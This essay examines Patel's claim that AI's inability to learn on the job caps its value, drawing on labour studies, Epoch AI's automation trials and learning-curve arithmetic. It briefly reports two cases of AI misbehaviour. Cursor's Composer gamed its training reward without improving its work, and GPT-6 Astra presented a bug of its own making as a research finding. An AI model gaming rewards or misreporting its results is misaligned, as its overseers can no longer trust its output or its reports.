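Researchers have mostly tested AI agents over the equivalent of a few days in a job, but Patel's argument about learning on the job concerns months. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours trying to make language models useful for his podcast. He rated their work 5 out of 10 when they tidied a transcript or picked out a clip for social media. They never improved, so he kept paying a person to rewrite the transcripts. He thought that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, because the models could do many separate tasks but couldn't build up knowledge of a job as an employee does. He expects a "huge discontinuity" in their value once they can.

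He developed the case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* and again in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Taken together, the essays make this argument:

1. Workers learn much of what makes them valuable on the job.
2. AI systems cannot learn it.
3. Longer context windows, better notes and broader training before release are no substitute.
4. So supplying this one ability would sharply raise the value of AI.
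5. Copies of a model could pool what they learn, which would raise it further.

### How much of a worker's value comes from the job

Patel's best illustration comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage (a type of immune cell) or just looked like one. The AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thinks the researcher missed why people are useful. Each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, the biologist has many other small tasks, and building a separate training process for each would cost more than it saved.

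If an engineer needs 20 hours to build the macrophage classifier, and the task takes the biologist 10 minutes a week, the laboratory would need 120 weeks to recover the engineer's time. If an AI agent could build the classifier for the price of one hour of the engineer's time, the laboratory would recover the cost in six weeks. This part of Patel's case weakens as models become better programmers, although somebody still has to label the slides and check the results.

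The evidence on people supports a moderate version of the first premise. New windshield installers, and beginners in the Danish jobs that take longest to learn, seem to start at about 65 per cent of the output they eventually reach. Learning on the job therefore raises a newcomer's output by roughly half, which is a large gain but hardly a discontinuity. The gain was far larger in insurance sales, where newcomers sold almost nothing.

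Output alone understates the problem with a worker who never learns, because she also keeps needing help. The invented employee who produced 60 units of value in her first month used 30 units' worth of her colleagues' time and cost 100 to employ. No employer would keep her if every month were like the first. An AI system with the same output and the same need for help would still be worth using if it cost 5, because it would leave a surplus of 25. A model that can't learn the job may still be worth having if its work is worth more than the cost of checking it.

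The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agreed with much of Patel's June 2025 essay, but in a reply reproduced below it, he guessed that something other than learning on the job was holding AI back on most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, models could not yet match what a person does in three hours, and they usually failed because they were confused or bad at working independently.

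Events since then have mostly favoured Greenblatt on this point. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has solved major open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. Developers achieved nearly all of this by training models before release. However, these fields suit AI unusually well, because a computer can often check the answer and much of what a programmer needs to know is in her employer's code.

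Freelance work is a harder test for Patel's argument, because a freelancer often has no previous experience with the client. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results for the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI agent's work with a paid professional's. When the index was released, the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 per cent of projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 per cent, partly because of better software around the model.

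AI's lack of time with the employer is unlikely to explain why it failed on five projects out of six, because the professional who succeeded probably had little or no time there either. However, the professional may have spent years learning the trade on other jobs, and much of what an animator knows isn't written down. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that AI mainly lacks knowledge of a particular employer, but it doesn't show how much of what people learn by practising an occupation is missing from AI.

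### Whether reinforcement learning can resemble human learning

Patel thinks people learn a job in a way that reinforcement learning doesn't capture. His video editors became very good without anyone building practice exercises for each part of their work. They noticed small things and thought about what the audience liked.

Greenblatt's best guess is that people mostly learn by noticing that something went well or badly, sometimes because a coworker told them, and then adjusting. A developer could train an AI system in much the same way, using outside feedback along with the system's own checks on its work. He sees two reasons why this currently works worse for AI:

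- Models are worse at judging their own work, especially once training rewards them for work that they judge to be good.
- Models learn less from each example, which matters most when feedback is scarce.

He considers both to be differences of degree. The first is visible in Cursor's live training, where Composer found ways to score well without doing better work. On the second, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* gives a rough estimate that models are about a millionth as sample-efficient as people during training. A difference of degree that large could matter as much in practice as a difference in kind. But developers can compensate for it by creating many practice tasks, spending more computing power where feedback is scarce, and training a model once for use everywhere. Greenblatt expected these methods to help a lot, and thought AI would probably automate AI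 research completely before it matched the best people at learning on the job.

He also thought ordinary fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) with a little reinforcement learning could handle Patel's podcast tasks. On this view, Patel needed a convenient product more than a scientific breakthrough.

In December 2025 Patel answered by pointing out that AI companies were paying for training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He argued that this would be a waste of money if those companies were close to a system that learned like a person, because people don't rehearse every program they might one day need. He thought robotics showed the same gap. A person with very little training can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, so he reasoned that the hardware is good enough and the robots must lack the ability to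 learn.

The robotics example is the stronger of the two. A company might sensibly teach a model Excel once even if the model could learn it on the job, just as an employer prefers applicants who already know it. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* accepts this for common tools but then argues from skills that only one company needs.

AI systems can now learn on the job to some extent, so the claim that they can't is false if taken literally. Agents that keep their experience do better on many tasks, though the gains are modest and uneven. Learning within a single session has improved a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, which requires a model to explore and solve unfamiliar environments, the test's organisers told OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. This result doesn't show that the model would retain anything it learned after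 the session. A more accurate claim is that models learn quickly within a session but keep too little of what they learn.

### Long contexts, notes and broader training

If a model learns well within a session, one solution is to make the session very long. Patel makes this case himself in his 2026 essay. People say a new employee isn't net productive for six months, so the context window could be made long enough to hold those six months. Training is inefficient, but a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions.

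*Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay defending this approach, estimates how long a model could keep adding notes before it ran out of room. Suppose a model has a context window of a million tokens and reserves half of it for the current task. It does ten tasks a day, and after each one it writes 1,000 tokens of notes that stay in the window permanently, along with longer documentation that it stores on disk and looks up when needed. The notes would fill the other half of the window in 50 days. The essay treats this as close to the worst case, because few people memorise thousands of words of new information every day. At 1,000 tokens a day, the space would last 500 days.

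By then the developer will have released a better model with a larger context window. The new model receives the old one's notes, shortens them and continues the work. General intelligence improves only with a new model, but the notes pass knowledge of the employer from one model to the next. A customised set of weights would be harder to carry over, because the developer might have to repeat the training for each new model.

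This plan also depends heavily on the notes. If each task uses 500,000 tokens, ten tasks a day for six months (about 125 working days) produce 625 million tokens of experience, which is 625 times the size of the window. The model has to reduce each task to 1,000 tokens, a five-hundredth of its original length, and rely on being able to find the rest.

Patel found that when Claude Code ran out of space and summarized its session, it would often undo an improvement that he and the agent had worked hard to find, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expected the problem to be worse in fields that depend less on text.

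*Prosaic Continual Learning* agrees that models have been poor at writing notes. It explains that the task is hard because the model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy wouldn't, and then predict how that copy will react to a few lines of text. Some models also bring up old notes where they aren't relevant.

The essay proposes training for the skill directly. A model would finish a task and write its notes, and a new copy would then attempt further tasks with those notes available. About 89 per cent would be similar to the first task, 10 per cent unrelated and 1 per cent identical. The reward would depend on how well all the copies did, with a penalty for long notes. The unrelated tasks would teach the model to ignore notes that don't apply. According to the essay, this is an untested sketch, and the length penalty might produce notes that people can hardly read.

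Better notes would weaken Patel's third premise for knowledge that people can write down, which covers a good deal of office work. A claims agent can use a payment rule whether it is in a note or in its weights. Notes are less promising for knowledge such as how to identify a macrophage, though a model could keep some labelled slides in its context. Notes also can't make up for poor use of information. At the simulated bank, models failed most tasks even when given exactly the right documents.

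Patel's other objection is that leaving the lessons outside the weights wastes them. He estimates that 30 to 50 per cent of an AI company's computing power goes on running models for users, and he says none of that work improves the model. He also argues that people remember selectively, and that condensing experience helps them see general patterns. This may be true, but even if learning outside the weights is worse, it could still be good enough for most jobs.

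Broader training is the remaining substitute for learning on the job. Patel doubts that it can prepare AI for tasks that nobody can restart and practise thousands of times, and he saw the slow progress of computer use as evidence. Since then, GPT-6 Astra has scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 per cent, taking about 75 minutes.

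Games give a rough idea of how well broad training carries over to something new. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months leading models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty. The game is almost ten years old, so the models' training data may include a lot of writing about it. On the hardest setting of its 2026 sequel, GPT-6 Astra won 35 per cent of runs, against an estimated 95 per cent for top human players. The model evidently brought some general skill to the newer game, but the human experts also had time to practise.

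### Why models failed Epoch AI's own tasks

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, which are messier than games. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt per task and no human help.

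The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against concluding that the models are 65 per cent of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier standards, and Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if an employee had submitted them.

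Newer models also fell short. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Missing job knowledge could explain part of the failure. The models got what a new employee gets on arrival, but Epoch judged them by the standard it expects of its staff. A person who fell short on the first attempt would hear why, try again, and perhaps meet that standard in a few months, but the test ended before the models could start learning this way.

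However, the failures that Hong and colleagues describe look more general. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented those blanks as an important finding about the models. A competent researcher hired from elsewhere should have caught this mistake on her first day.

The graphic design failure is harder to classify. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style and still produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. The designer may have learned the house style through months of corrections, but a good designer from outside would probably also have seen that the chart was cluttered.

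The pilot experiment is also an example of Greenblatt's problem of self-checking, which would limit the benefit of learning on the job too. A worker who takes her own mistake for a discovery won't learn the right lesson from it, and if a model does the same, giving it a perfect memory would mostly preserve its mistakes.

Mercor, a company that sells AI training data and tests, hired 12 junior accountants to do simplified versions of tasks from its benchmark (Barton, 2026, *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*). They scored about 37 per cent on average. On four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent in all 20 attempts and took less than ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The tasks were well defined, and neither the accountants nor the model had any experience of the employer.

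Epoch's work was both more open-ended and more dependent on one organisation than Mercor's, so comparing the two tests can't separate the effects of these differences. Within Epoch's tasks, though, models did better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments and interpreting results. All of that work was for the same employer, which suggests that weak judgement explains more of the failure than missing job knowledge does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because open-ended work may also depend more on unwritten local standards.

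Epoch could separate the two explanations by giving experienced outsiders the same files, one attempt and no help. If they also fell well short, missing job knowledge would be the more likely cause. Epoch could also correct a model's work on several tasks and then measure how well the model does on a new one.

### A jump or a series of steps

Even if learning on the job proves very valuable, the value may arrive gradually. Patel said in his first essay that he expected a flawed early version before a good one. By December 2025 he was comparing the problem to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers were still improving. He expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026, but he thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years. He expected that by 2030 AI companies would earn hundreds of billions of dollars without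 having automated all knowledge work.

This changes the fourth premise considerably. The total gain can be enormous even if it comes gradually. Existing products already fit the gradual version, since they keep notes between sessions and companies retrain their models on users' reactions.

Small improvements in ability can still produce a large change on a particular task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and one mistake spoils the result. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time finishes about 36 per cent of jobs without a mistake. At 98 per cent it finishes 67 per cent of them, and at 99.5 per cent it finishes 90 per cent. At some level of reliability, the employer can stop checking every job. AI has already reached that level for basic charts at Epoch. Epoch now partly automates the work, and it dropped the task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable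 chart on the first try.

But AI becomes reliable enough to automate different tasks at different times. Epoch automated charts while graphic design still needed a person. Across a whole economy, thousands of these jumps would add up to a fairly smooth rise in value. The mechanism also applies to any improvement in reliability, not just learning on the job.

The strongest argument for a sudden rise is that much unused potential, often called an overhang, has built up while this ability has been missing. Greenblatt estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to use 10²⁷ on a single training run before long, equivalent to more than 3,000 lifetimes. If somebody found a method that learned as much from each example as a person does, with a similar amount of calculation, existing computers would be enough to produce systems far beyond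 human ability almost at once.

Greenblatt cautiously concludes from this that AI will either keep learning less than people do from each example or need far more computing power per example to match them. In the second case, the computing power required would slow the change down. The overhang argument shows that a jump is possible, but only with a method that is as good as human learning and needs little computing power from the start. New methods are often unreliable and need a lot of computing power at first.

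Automating AI research could also shorten the steps. Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, replied to Patel that their main disagreement was about when flexible learning during use would arrive. Patel gave it even odds by 2032, while the *AI 2027* writer gave it even odds by the end of 2028 because automated research would speed everything up. In the scenario, developers retrain models on recent work every week, and later every day, before they find a more elegant method.

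Patel finds it implausible that AI systems that can't learn as a child does could discover how to create that ability. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* replies that they would only have to speed up ordinary research, so that 5 to 15 years of progress took 1 to 3. AI's success in mathematics makes Patel's doubt look weaker than in 2025, because models without this kind of learning have now solved problems that people had failed to solve for decades. However, a proof is much easier to check than a new learning method, which researchers would have to test over long stretches of real work.

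Patel also rejects the idea that companies would take years to adopt a system that learned like a person. He quotes the writer Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled, experienced immigrants fit into an economy immediately. This overstates a little how quickly people adapt, since Danish managers thought that even a hire with ten years of relevant experience would need about a year to master the jobs that take longest to learn. An AI system could avoid some of that delay by reading a company's files in minutes, but it would still have to wait for the results of its own work.

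### What 10,000 copies could learn

Copies of a model might be able to merge their experience, which people can't do. In Patel's most dramatic scenario, one AI system does every job in the world and learns from all of them. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that there could be almost 2 billion AI agents in the near future, though this is an upper estimate that assumes they run on cheap models.

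Suppose 10,000 copies work for a year and gain 10,000 worker-years of experience between them. Suppose too that the cost of a piece of work falls by 20 per cent with each doubling of experience, the rate that engineers once used for aircraft. Going from 1 worker-year to 10,000 takes log₂(10,000) ≈ 13.3 doublings, so the cost falls to

0.8^13.3 ≈ 0.05

or about 5 per cent of what it was after one worker-year. A single worker with the same learning curve would bring it down only to about 30 per cent in 40 years.

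The calculation assumes that every copy's experience is useful to all the others. If each copy works for a different employer and everything it learns is specific to that employer, pooling adds nothing, so each copy has one worker-year of useful experience and the cost stays at 100 per cent. The table shows other cases, on the assumption that shareable and employer-specific knowledge affect separate parts of the cost.

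| Share of the cost that depends on employer-specific knowledge | One copy per employer | Ten copies per employer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 5% |
| Half | 53% | 26% |
| All | 100% | 48% |

If half the cost depends on local knowledge and each employer has one copy, even a billion copies could not bring the cost below 50 per cent. The cost depends mostly on how much of the experience transfers, and less on the learning rate. If costs fell by only 10 per cent per doubling but all experience transferred, they would still drop to about 25 per cent.

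Poor sample efficiency makes this even more important, because having many copies can make up for slow learning only when they are learning the same thing. A reader argues in another comment below Patel's December essay that a collective of copies could need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn faster, because it has tens of thousands of copies collecting it. At that rate, the 10,000 worker-years in the example would be worth ten, and the cost would fall to about 48 per cent if everything transferred. But a single copy learning one employer's habits would gain only a thousandth of a worker-year.

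This works against Patel's own argument. He argues that learning on the job matters because skills differ between companies and even from day to day, but pooling across employers helps only with skills that many companies share. Both kinds of skill exist, so his claims don't contradict each other, but the more he relies on local knowledge, the less he can expect from pooling across employers. A large employer could still pool what its own copies learn, including local knowledge, but confidentiality would often prevent pooling between employers.

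The 20 per cent rate is also borrowed from aircraft factories, where better tools and planning caused much of the fall in cost. Copies working at the same time are likely to make many of the same discoveries, and some lessons take just as long to learn however many copies there are. A pool of tax agents might handle a million returns in a year and still see only one year's changes in tax law.

Patel himself expects diminishing returns. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he suggests that the first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next 1,000 less, and he doubts that the millionth would see anything important that the others had missed. He also doubts that pooling these lessons would give one company a permanent lead, because rivals could use a new feature to work out how it was built, and earlier advantages, such as having more users to learn from, had not stopped competitors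 from catching up.
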